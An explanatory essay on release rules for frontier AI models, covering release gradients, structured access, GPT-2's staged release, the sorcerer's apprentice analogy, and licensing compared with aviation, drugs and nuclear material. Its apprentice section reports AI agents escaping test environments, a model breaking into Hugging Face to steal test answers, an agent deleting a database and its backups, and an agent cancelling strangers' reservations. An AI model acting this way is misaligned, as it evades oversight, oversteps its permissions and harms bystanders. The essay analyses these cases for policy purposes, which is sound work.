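# Rules for Releasing Powerful AI Capabilities

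## What counts as releasing an AI capability?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build general-purpose AI models, which are programs that write text and computer code, answer questions in most fields and increasingly carry out long tasks without help. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Releasing a model means letting people outside the company use it or take a copy of it.

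Releasing most software is a commercial decision. Releasing a frontier model also raises a safety question, because the knowledge that helps a security engineer or a biologist can also help an attacker. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Release rules would determine who may obtain such capabilities, when, and after what checks.

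### Models, weights and the software around them

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over billions or trillions of examples so that the network makes fewer mistakes. For the largest models, the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The trained weights are numbers stored in a file. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model, and can train it further for a small fraction of the original cost.

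Releasing a model's weights weakens its safeguards, the measures that limit what users can get from it. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, which changes the weights themselves. They also run separate software on their servers that blocks harmful questions or answers, caps the number of queries a user may send, and monitors accounts for abuse. A person who downloads the weights can run the model without that software and can train the refusals away. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), for under $200 of computing.

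A model by itself only turns an input into an output. It needs a harness to act in the world, which is ordinary software that gives it tools such as a web browser or a memory, feeds the results back to it and directs its next step. Bengio and colleagues call this "scaffolding". They also distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a finished system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access.

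A capability is something a model can do in a given setting, such as finding an unknown flaw in a piece of software. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that what frontier systems can do depends on context, how people prompt them and the tools connected to them. The same weights may be fairly harmless in a chat window and much less so in software that somebody else builds around them six months later. A product can also withhold most of a model's ability. Google once sold an image service that could recognise faces, but limited it to a particular set of celebrities and to customers it had approved. An authority that approves a product has therefore not necessarily approved, or even seen, everything the underlying model can do.

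### The release gradient

Release has many degrees, though people tend to argue about it as a choice between open and closed. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) identifies six levels among the systems that developers announced from 2018 to 2022: fully closed; gradual or staged release; hosted access through a website or app; access through an API, which lets other programs send queries to the model; downloadable; and fully open, where the developer also publishes the training data and code. Four positions on this gradient matter most for questions of control.

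| Release option | Who can use the model | What the developer can monitor | Whether the developer can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer's staff, or some of them | All use, if it keeps records | Yes |
| Restricted access | Vetted people or organisations | Accounts and queries, as long as the weights stay on its servers | Largely, by closing accounts |
| Public service | Anyone who signs up | Accounts and queries, from far more users | Largely, by changing or withdrawing the service |
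| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware, owned or rented | Nothing after the download | No |

Internal use, or internal deployment, sits at the fully closed end of Solaiman's scale. Outsiders may not know that the model exists, but its developer may still use it heavily. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety and oversight work. It calls for ways to alert outside authorities when such internal deployments cross regulatory thresholds.

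Under restricted access, a developer either hosts the model for approved users or gives them the weights. Hosting lets the developer monitor those users and cut them off; Anthropic chose a restricted release for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. The restriction is much weaker when users receive the weights. Solaiman calls gated downloads unreliable because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot see them do it. Weights can also leak before the developer means to publish them. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked 12 days in.

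A public service is easier to withdraw. In 2022 Meta took down the demo of its Galactica language model within three days, after users pointed out how readily it could produce disinformation. But withdrawal doesn't remove the answers people have already received, and a rival may have used those answers to train its own model, a technique known as distillation. Bengio and colleagues warn that distillation can spread advanced capabilities even from models whose weights were never released.

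*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that set models with downloadable weights apart: broader access, more room to customise, the ability to run and adapt the model locally, no way to rescind access and no way to monitor use. People want open weights for the first three, but publishing the weights also brings the last two. Toh and Jain add that other people retrain, merge and compress a published model, then publish the results, so a regulator can learn little about these new versions from a safety test of the original.

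Hardware limits some of this. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight high-end graphics processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. But people can rent such machines, and a small distilled version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 ran on a personal computer. The cost keeps out some users for some time but gives the developer no control over the others.

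### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022), published a year before Solaiman's paper, offered a theory of the hosted part of this range. Shevlane started from the observation that a trained model is both information, in a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that people can run. Publishing the weights gives people both, whereas a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can let people use the tool without giving them the information.

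Shevlane calls this kind of controlled interaction structured access, and it needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model, for what, and how much. Some are part of the model, such as trained refusals, and others are procedures, such as vetting customers. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering the model or building their own version without the limits. Without these, the use controls do not last, because a user who holds the weights can retrain the model.

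Shevlane's cautionary example is DialoGPT, a chatbot from Microsoft. Its researchers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. Users who found a substitute online had the whole chatbot, while those who could not replace the code had a useless file. He concludes that a developer cannot separate good uses from bad ones by choosing which parts of the information to publish, since people end up knowing either too little to use the model or enough to use it for anything.

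His early example of the alternative was GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. OpenAI kept the model on its own servers and sorted proposed uses into those it considered safe, those it banned (such as spam), and those it judged case by case. OpenAI could monitor queries, block customers who broke the rules, and change the rules later.

Critics object that this lets a few companies, which also have something to sell, decide who gets a powerful technology. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. He also argues that open weights spread power less than they appear to, because they let each person use a model but give them no say over how anyone else uses it. On the first reply, the objection stands until someone sets up that oversight. The second reply seems right about collective decisions,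 but it leaves out that people who run open weights have no provider who can read their queries, change their model or shut it off.

### GPT-2, 2019

The first prominent attempt to release a language model in steps came before either of these frameworks, and Solaiman was the lead author of OpenAI's report on it. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters (roughly, weights) trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. It could continue a prompt with paragraphs of coherent prose, which was new at the time. OpenAI withheld the full model because, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019), people might use it to generate misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse, spam and phishing. The company published a much smaller version without the training data or code, and called the decision an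 experiment.

OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model was unusual because AI researchers normally shared their trained models. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported the day after the announcement that academic language researchers had reacted mostly with hostility. Some thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity.

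By May OpenAI was calling its approach staged release, which means making a model available in steps, to more people or in stronger versions, with checks between the steps. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that the nine months were meant to let OpenAI study each size before publishing the next and to give everyone else time to prepare. Meanwhile, groups at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin studied the larger versions under agreement with OpenAI.

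The findings were mixed:

- **Persuasiveness.** Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small last step as a reason to publish the full model.
- **Adaptation.** Researchers at Middlebury retrained GPT-2 on extremist writing of four kinds and got usable synthetic propaganda.
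- **Detection.** OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's output. In August OpenAI had put the accuracy that a working system would probably need at 99.9% or more.
- **Misuse.** OpenAI found people discussing misuse on public forums, but no strong evidence of anyone doing it.

It is hard to tell from this how much the staging achieved. OpenAI was monitoring public forums, where it could hope to spot amateurs, and it admitted that it largely could not see what states and sophisticated criminals were doing. GPT-2 may also have been too weak to do much harm even if released all at once. And OpenAI did not fully control the schedule. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. A student in Munich who planned to publish his own replication changed his mind after talking to other researchers, but a group at Brown University published a similar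 model, partly to show that it could be done. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that keeping the model secret would not work for long, because motivated people could rebuild it.

Shevlane does not count GPT-2's staged release as structured access. The smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, so limiting size was a crude way to hold back a dangerous ability. Each step also put weights on the internet, where OpenAI could not take them back. If Middlebury's results had been more worrying, OpenAI could only have cancelled the next step.

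Later releases were still staged, but they gave users access to a hosted model instead of its weights. OpenAI offered GPT-3 to approved users through an API and kept the weights. Its image generator DALL·E 2 began as a hosted service and opened to outside software seven months later. In both cases, OpenAI could still tighten access after granting it. Solaiman's survey shows that after GPT-2, large companies also moved towards closed or limited access for their stronger models.

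Developers also continued to give outside researchers early access, which could still give them influence over what those researchers published. OpenAI's partners had to submit their manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher and get its written approval, which it could refuse only on safety grounds. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford, warned that testers might fear losing access if they published unflattering results. It proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access.

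### Where a rule can apply

Developers made all of these decisions about their own models. A government that wants to intervene has to choose from four points at which to do so.

A rule can regulate the building of a model, for instance by setting a level of capability that nobody may exceed. Toh and Jain distinguish this from the question of who may obtain a capability once it exists, and complain that debates about release conflate the two. A rule can also regulate internal use, as the Singapore proposals on internal deployment aim to do. It can regulate release, by requiring tests, safeguards or permission before outsiders get access. Or it can regulate what people do with the model afterwards, as when several US cities barred their police from using facial recognition.

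According to Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which is based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, regulation of new technology usually applies at the point of sale or use and leaves creation and spread mostly alone. This approach works when an authority can find the users and stop them. It works badly for downloaded weights, which anyone can run unobserved, so the case for acting earlier is strongest there. However, a rule on release would not bind a company that keeps its strongest model in-house and uses it there.

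## What does the sorcerer's apprentice story say about AI?

The sorcerer's apprentice is an old story about a young man who uses magic to make a household object fetch water, cannot make it stop, and floods the house. Writers have applied it to machines since at least 1960, and several used it in 2026 to argue that AI companies are starting things they cannot control. They draw different lessons from it, some of which have little to do with release.

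### The tale in Lucian and Goethe

The oldest known version of the story is in Lucian's *Philopseudes sive incredulus*, a satirical dialogue from the second century, which Oxford published in English in 1905. A sceptic called Tychiades visits an old man, Eucrates, whose learned guests are swapping ghost stories. Eucrates recalls that as a student in Egypt he befriended Pancrates, a scribe who had spent 23 years underground studying magic. At each inn, Pancrates dressed up a broom or a pestle and spoke a spell, and it drew water and cooked until he spoke a second spell that turned it back into wood. He shared his other secrets freely but kept this one to himself. One day Eucrates hid in a dark corner and overheard the first spell, which was three syllables long.

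The next day, while Pancrates was at the market, Eucrates set a pestle to carrying water. After it brought one full pitcher, he told it to stop, but it carried on until the house was full of water. When he cut it in two with an axe, both halves fetched water. Pancrates came back, turned the halves into wood, and left Eucrates for good. One of the guests asks whether Eucrates can still make a man out of a pestle. Eucrates replies that he can, but that he can't turn the man back into a pestle.

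In Goethe's poem *Der Zauberlehrling* (1797), the young man is an apprentice whose master has left him at home to do the chores. He has forgotten the word that stops the magic, whereas Lucian's Eucrates never knew it. The endings differ more. Goethe's old master returns, sends the broom back to its corner, and declares that only he may call up such spirits, for his own purposes. The apprentice therefore still has someone who can control the magic, while Eucrates knows only half of the spell and has lost the one person who knew the rest. De Backer (2026) complains in *When the flooding cannot be stopped* that Disney's film *Fantasia* made the story milder still, since the flood vanishes in a second and nobody gets hurt.

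### Wiener's literal-minded machines

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that nothing comes out of a machine except what people put in, so people can always step in and change what it does. One of his counterexamples was a checkers program that used the record of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of this, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

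Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they built, but he worried that they would understand it too late, because machines work so much faster than people do. He compared the operator of such a machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who falls over because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. An off switch is not much use to an operator who doesn't know when to press it. Wiener illustrated this with the apprentice, who might have drowned before finding the counter-spell if he had had to look it up in his master's library. He added a modern case, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

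Wiener concluded that if people use a machine that acts too fast and too irrevocably for them to interfere, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". A badly worded order turns from a nuisance into a disaster when nobody can correct it.

In *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), Wiener retold Goethe's version and called the master's return a deus ex machina, a convenient rescue from outside the plot. He thought W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw" followed the idea through more honestly. In that story, a couple wish on a talisman for £200 and receive it as a payment from the factory where a machine has just killed their son. The magic in these tales grants exactly what was asked for, and Wiener expected learning machines to be just as literal. A machine set to win a war game would sacrifice its own side unless the definition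 of winning included that side's survival.

He would not ride in the first automatically steered car unless it had a handle he could use to take over. He thought failsafe devices were useful against dangers that engineers already understand, such as a pump that might explode under pressure, but of very little value against a danger that nobody has recognised. He also described "gadget worshipers", people who admire machines partly because leaving a dangerous decision to a machine lets them avoid responsibility for it.

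### Three lessons

The lesson Wiener stressed most is that a machine does what it is told, not what its user wanted. Recent cases are good evidence for this. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026) describes three from 2026. An AI agent doing a routine job deleted a company's database and all its backups. An unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a hacking test and broke into another company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers. A third agent got its user into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations. *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, likens the state of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) to Goethe's poem. It notes that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot had all reported AIs escaping their test environments.

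This lesson is only a moderately strong argument for release rules. A regulator could reasonably require developers to check, before they sell an agent, that it won't delete a customer's backups. But the OpenAI model was still in testing, so a rule that applied only at release would have come too late. The lesson also leaves out deliberate misuse, which is the main reason developers have restricted their models. When an attacker asks for a way into a hospital's network and the model supplies one, it has done exactly what the attacker wanted. No one in the story means harm, and a more obedient broom would have solved the apprentice's problem, but greater obedience in a model would make an attacker's work easier.

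Other readers take the story as a warning against starting what one cannot stop. *Why AI Needs Limits* (Karlson, 2026) applies it to people who build AI agents without knowing how to control them. This lesson bears most directly on release, because a developer can withdraw a hosted model but not published weights. A developer who publishes weights is like Eucrates, unable to stop what he started. The lesson therefore supports much stricter checks before publishing weights than before opening a hosted service.

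A third group blames the people. De Backer writes that he used to worry about the brooms and now thinks the apprentice is the problem. He cites Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who told the BBC that most AI labs can already shut their systems down, and that lawmakers may have to require a kill switch that outsiders can verify. On this account, the companies that know the stopping word are also the ones that would lose most by saying it. The software engineer Martin Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, similarly blames the model builders for weak controls, comparing the AI break-outs to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

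Whoever left the spell where a novice could get it may share the blame. In an English fairy tale of the same type, a magician goes out leaving his book of spells unlocked, and his pupil reads from it and summons a demon. Applied to AI, the tale supports release rules, along with guarding model weights against theft, vetting users, making developers liable for damage, and giving some outside body the power to order a halt. Lucian's version suggests these precautions can fail, because Pancrates guarded his secret and his student got it anyway.

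### Where the comparison breaks down

Some critics would drop such stories altogether. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that tales of AI manipulating people and seizing resources reveal more about people than about language models. Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) makes much the same complaint about Nick Bostrom's thought experiment of an AI that turns everything into paperclips. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, says in PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that machines going rogue is the wrong story and distracts from the real problem. Lucian might have agreed with these critics. He has a liar tell the apprentice tale, and Tychiades responds by begging the old men to stop teaching the children superstition. The critics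 are right that a fable is not evidence, but it can still be a handy way to describe Schneier and Raghavan's three cases, which are evidence, as long as readers keep in mind how the cases differ from the fable.

The largest difference between Goethe's story and AI is that Goethe's master knows the counter-spell and comes home in time. The developers of frontier models know the most about controlling them, but they have no reliable method yet. A government can take on the master's authority by passing a law, but the law won't provide that method. Lucian's version, which ends with the expert walking away, is closer to the real situation. Precautions before release are more important when there may be no rescue afterwards.

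The apprentice is also alone in the house, whereas AI has many competing developers, so if one holds back, another may go ahead. De Backer finds this problem in an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei argues that democracies can slow AI development only as far as their lead over authoritarian countries allows, and so should make the lead as large as possible. De Backer compares this to the apprentice reaching for the axe. The comparison seems a little unfair, because the axe could only make things worse, while a bigger lead could give a company room to slow down, if it chose to.

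*On the Loose*, a September 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, the newsletter of the policy writer Dean W. Ball, argues that although the agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet, their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so somebody could have cut the power as a last resort. This is probably right, but according to Platformer, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that the agents had gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, and that public evidence does not rule out their having copied their weights elsewhere. Cutting the power is also only an option once somebody knows there is a problem. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the agents were on the open internet for six days before anyone detected them, which is very close to the situation Wiener described with his ataxia patient.

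Once a model's weights have been downloaded, no single switch can shut down every copy. Copies don't multiply as easily as the apprentice's brooms, however, because each one needs expensive computing to run. Ball regards this cost as the only built-in limit on agents that copy themselves. He still expects some agents to pay for their own computing, move between providers and operate under no one's control, and he says he has met people who intend to release such agents on purpose. He thinks this is inevitable, so he also thinks that banning open-weight models won't prevent it and that people might even want more of these models for self-defence. His forecast may be correct, but it isn't a sufficient argument against rules, because he also writes that laws and institutions will influence how many such agents commit crimes, and because when the agents arrive matters to anyone who has to prepare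 for them.

### Pandora's box and the genie

The apprentice's flood is still rising at the story's crisis, so there is something left to save. The Greek myth of Pandora, who opens a container and lets every evil escape into the world for good, suggests that it is already too late. The security expert Bruce Schneier applied this myth to AI in June 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Fable, a version of its restricted Mythos model with added limits. In *The Anthropic "Fable" Saga Proves*, he argued that the danger lay in the general rise of AI capabilities and not in any one model, because better harnesses were already bringing cheaper models up to a similar level.

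By August, Schneier had switched to the image of a genie. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, he names Disney's apprentice as one example of "genie behaviour", in which a model grants a request in a way the user didn't want. He holds that no wording can exclude every such outcome, because human requests always leave things unsaid. For example, a person asked to get some coffee doesn't need to be told not to snatch a stranger's cup. He also calls all attempts at control futile, including limits on who may use a model, export controls, kill switches and pauses. Most of these measures apply only within national borders, and most don't cover models that people run on their own machines. He would rather see defenders get the best AI available.

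Part of that argument rests on the images, which support it poorly. In the *Arabian Nights* tale that Wiener retells, the fisherman flatters the jinni into climbing back into the jar, then shuts the lid and throws the jar into the sea. Hosted models can also be withdrawn. Anthropic shut off Fable for every user three days after releasing it, when the US government barred foreigners from access. Pandora's box fits published weights much better, but it opens only once, whereas AI developers produce a new and stronger model every few months. There is still time to decide about the next model even when it is too late to recall the weights of an earlier one.

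Schneier's objection that others will soon catch up is harder to answer and does not depend on any myth. If he is right, a rule on release can only delay the spread of a capability. In June he thought even a short delay might be useful if people spent it agreeing on what to do, but he doubted they would, because no existing institution can bind every developer.

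## Should AI models be approved like aircraft or medicines?

No company may sell a new airliner or medicine in the United States until a government agency has approved it. Licensing would apply the same rule to AI, so that a developer could not release a frontier model until an authority agreed that it was safe enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the US Senate in 2023 that his company supported licensing requirements, as *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for such a system, recalls. The central argument for licensing has four premises and a conclusion:

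1. Releasing a frontier model can gravely harm people who neither built it nor chose to use it.
2. The developer doesn't bear the full cost of that harm.
3. Nobody can undo the harm once the capability has spread.
4. An authority can assess the danger before release.
5. So the developer should have to get approval first.

The case for grave harm is strongest in cybersecurity. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The claim that nobody can undo the harm applies much more to published weights than to hosted models, and its importance also depends on how soon other developers reach the same capability. The claim that an authority can assess the danger is the most doubtful, because it depends on how reliable the tests are.

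Even if all four premises are true, requiring approval is justified only if it prevents more harm than it causes by delaying useful models, and if it works better than the alternatives. The main alternative is liability, under which developers release what they like and pay for any damage their models cause.

### Approval or lawsuits

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell named four considerations for deciding when a society should control a risk through lawsuits and when through safety rules: whether regulators or private parties know more about the risk, whether those parties could pay for all the harm they might do, whether anyone would sue them, and what each system costs to run.

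The strongest reason to prefer prior approval over lawsuits for frontier AI is that companies may be unable to pay for the harm they cause. An engineered pandemic could cost far more than any AI company owns. Because a company can't lose more than it has, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no further reason to be careful once the damages would exceed that amount. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan adds in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the threat can even make a developer less careful. If it expects a ruinous judgment, it may gamble on a risky new model because a big success is its only way to survive.

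Many victims would also struggle to sue. Someone whose hospital is hacked may never learn who did it or which model they used, and if the attacker ran downloaded weights, no provider will have a record. Blame would be hard to assign too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that lawsuits can deal with many harms from robots and self-driving cars, but considers them a weak way to govern the development of frontier models. Judges and juries would have to decide, case by case, how much care a developer should take to prevent its customers' crimes.

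One argument for liability is that it leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who understand their models far better than officials do. But Ramakrishnan points out that liability also gives developers a reason not to look for dangers, since whatever they find may become evidence in court. He thinks this is especially worrying in AI, where society relies on the companies to discover the risks. He defends negligence law as the best form of liability for AI, but concludes that independent reviewers must also have the power to check a developer's safety work before anyone gets hurt.

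Liability is also cheaper to run than approval, because courts act only after harm has occurred, while an approval agency has to review harmless models as well as dangerous ones. The cost of approval depends on how many models need review. *Certified Safe* predicts that few would, because a threshold based on the computing used in training would exempt all but the most capable.

On Shavell's conditions, the case for prior approval is good for catastrophic risks and poor for everyday ones, such as bad advice or a deleted database. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell showed that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and lawsuits deter too weakly.

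The law professor Gabriel Weil would give liability the central role, because he thinks the core problem is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them, and liability addresses this directly. He was replying to a Lawfare article in which Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung said they would probably choose regulation over tort law if forced to choose. Weil's argument holds only for damages that a company can afford to pay. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making all frontier AI companies jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot cover. This would give each company a reason to worry about its rivals' safety, though the worst disasters might still cost more than the whole industry could pay.

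### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described a difficulty with any rule that depends on foresight. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and customers depend on it and resist changes.

AI companies have already faced both sides of the dilemma. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that safety laws passed in 2023 or 2024 could easily have imposed pointless duties while missing the real risks. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety rules. He says that when a company fixes its requirements in advance, the ones that turn out to matter little may well take up 95% of the work, while some of the largest risks aren't covered at all. Anthropic therefore supported laws that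 only required developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. By 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, but the industry had become much harder to restrain. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report that large US technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI that year.

The dilemma has exceptions. *Social Control of Technological Risks* (2016), by the environmental law professor Edward Parson, observes that rich democracies have controlled many technological risks fairly well since Collingridge wrote. Parson finds that knowledge of a risk can make up for a limited ability to control it, and vice versa. Engineers cannot predict every way an airliner or a nuclear reactor might fail, but these risks can still be controlled because competent organisations run a limited number of standardised or closely watched systems, several layers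 of protection can be built in, and hardly anyone argues against strict safety.

Parson put AI among the hard cases, along with synthetic biology and nanotechnology, because it is a loose collection of abilities whose harm depends on how people use them. A rule that applies to anything called "AI" may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones. He was writing before large language models existed. Frontier AI now looks somewhat more like aviation, because a handful of companies train the strongest models in very large data centres, but models with published weights still fit his description of a hard case.

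Collingridge advised choosing decisions that people can correct quickly and cheaply. A staged release of a hosted model meets that test, unlike publishing its weights. Parson would go further and impose controls on high-stakes technologies before anyone knows exactly which controls are right, provided the authority can loosen or tighten them later. He admits that this would move some power from elected bodies to experts.

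### Amodei's comparison with aviation

Amodei argues that AI, "at least at the current stage", is best compared to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He would model AI regulation on agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Frontier models would undergo technical tests and audits, and the government could block or reverse the release of any model that failed. To limit political abuse, he would confine this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up the other three by automating research. Anthropic published a similar legislative proposal with his essay.

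He also thinks the comparison may not last. He writes that the most powerful systems may, perhaps relatively soon, threaten humanity as a whole and look more like nuclear material that people could turn into weapons. They might then need stricter rules than the ones he proposes, but he thinks it is too early to design those rules.

Amodei runs one of the companies that would need approval, so the process would burden his own business. It may also benefit him, since *Certified Safe* warns that approval could be too expensive for small companies and new entrants. In the same essay, Amodei complains that drug regulators are too slow and too pessimistic about the new medicines AI will produce. He explains that AI creates risks nobody has handled before, whereas existing agencies already deal with medicines and may only be overwhelmed by their number. The distinction is reasonable, but a new AI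 agency could become just as slow.

### Aircraft certification

The FAA approves the design of each new aircraft. The manufacturer proposes the design, then works with the agency on tests to show that it meets federal safety requirements. Engineers put prototypes under load, run them in extreme conditions and fly them, and the FAA checks the results before it allows production. The agency can also ground aircraft already in service, as it did with most Boeing 737-9s in January 2024 after a panel blew out of one in flight.

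*Certified Safe* credits this process with limiting deaths in US commercial aviation to two from 2010 to 2022, with more than ten million flights a year. A collision between an airliner and an army helicopter killed 67 people near Washington in January 2025, but the airliner's design did not cause the crash. Pilot training, air traffic control and crash investigations also contribute to aviation's safety record.

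The 737 MAX is the best-known failure of aircraft certification. The FAA delegates much of its checking to the manufacturers' own employees, who know the aircraft best and would be hard to replace. On the MAX, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing made this software more powerful during development, and key FAA officials didn't know. One MAX crashed in October 2018 and another in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Between the crashes, the FAA let the plane keep flying, although its analysts had estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime.

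An AI regulator would be even more tempted to delegate, because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Outside testers are not fully independent either. Ramakrishnan notes that former employees of the AI companies founded many of the leading testing groups, and that these groups depend on the companies' goodwill for access to models.

*Certified Safe* adapts the FAA's aircraft certification process to AI. A developer would need permission before a very large training run, agree on requirements with the regulator while the model was training, and then show by experiment that the model met each one. The requirements would be hard to write. Aircraft engineers know how much load a wing must bear, but nobody has a comparable list for a model that people can use for almost anything. Unlike airline passengers, some users will also spend months trying to defeat the safeguards. And modifying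 a certified jet to make it dangerous would cost far more than removing the safety training from Llama 2, which cost about $200.

### Drug approval

In 1937 the US company S. E. Massengill sold a liquid form of the antibiotic sulfanilamide after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent nearly all its inspectors and chemists to collect the 234 gallons that remained. In response, Congress passed a law the next year requiring companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it.

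Under the 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug unless the FDA objected within 60 days. When a company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the application open by repeatedly asking for more data, until doctors in Europe found that the drug caused severe birth defects. Congress then extended the deadline to 180 days and required proof that drugs work. Anyone who writes a deadline into an AI law also has to decide whether a developer may go ahead when the time runs out.

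A company tests a drug for toxicity, then runs trials in several phases, which can involve thousands of patients, and the FDA takes 6 to 10 months to review the results. This process has kept many useless and dangerous drugs off the market, but it has also delayed good ones. The process still misses harms that appear only in wide use. The painkiller Vioxx was on sale for five years before its maker withdrew it in 2004 over heart attacks and strokes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* argues that unexpected behaviour after release is also a problem in AI, citing the threats that Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users soon after its launch.

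Drug trials measure effects on ordinary patients, who want to get well. A model's danger depends on what its most skilled and determined abusers can do, and no sample of volunteers represents them. The FDA also approves drugs for particular uses, though doctors may prescribe them for others, while a general-purpose model has no list of approved uses. Restricting access to a model is the closest equivalent to requiring a prescription. But regulators cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them, whereas the FDA could collect bottles of the poisonous medicine Elixir Sulfanilamide in 1937.

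### Nuclear material

Some people think nuclear technology is already a better comparison for AI than aviation. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, all of which have peaceful uses but could also cause mass destruction.

Nuclear rules govern who may make and hold nuclear material. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses companies to hold enriched uranium and plutonium. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't diverting civilian material to make them. They rely largely on bookkeeping. Plants weigh and record their material, and inspectors count it, take samples, seal containers and watch camera footage. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so inspectors know how large a discrepancy would matter.

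This has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Alliances and treaties contributed to that, as well as inspections. There were also failures. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea left the main treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

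Excessive caution also causes harm. The Chernobyl accident killed about 35 people soon after it happened, and experts project roughly 4,000 more deaths from it. Parson compares this toll with the 13,200 Americans a year who were dying of respiratory illness from coal power in 2010. If fear of reactors kept coal plants open, it probably caused deaths.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium. Chips are physical, scarce and countable, so governments could track shipments and keep large numbers of them away from terrorists. Model weights are different because a thief can copy them without removing the original. Once the weights are public, controlling chips limits only how many copies people can run and how fast.

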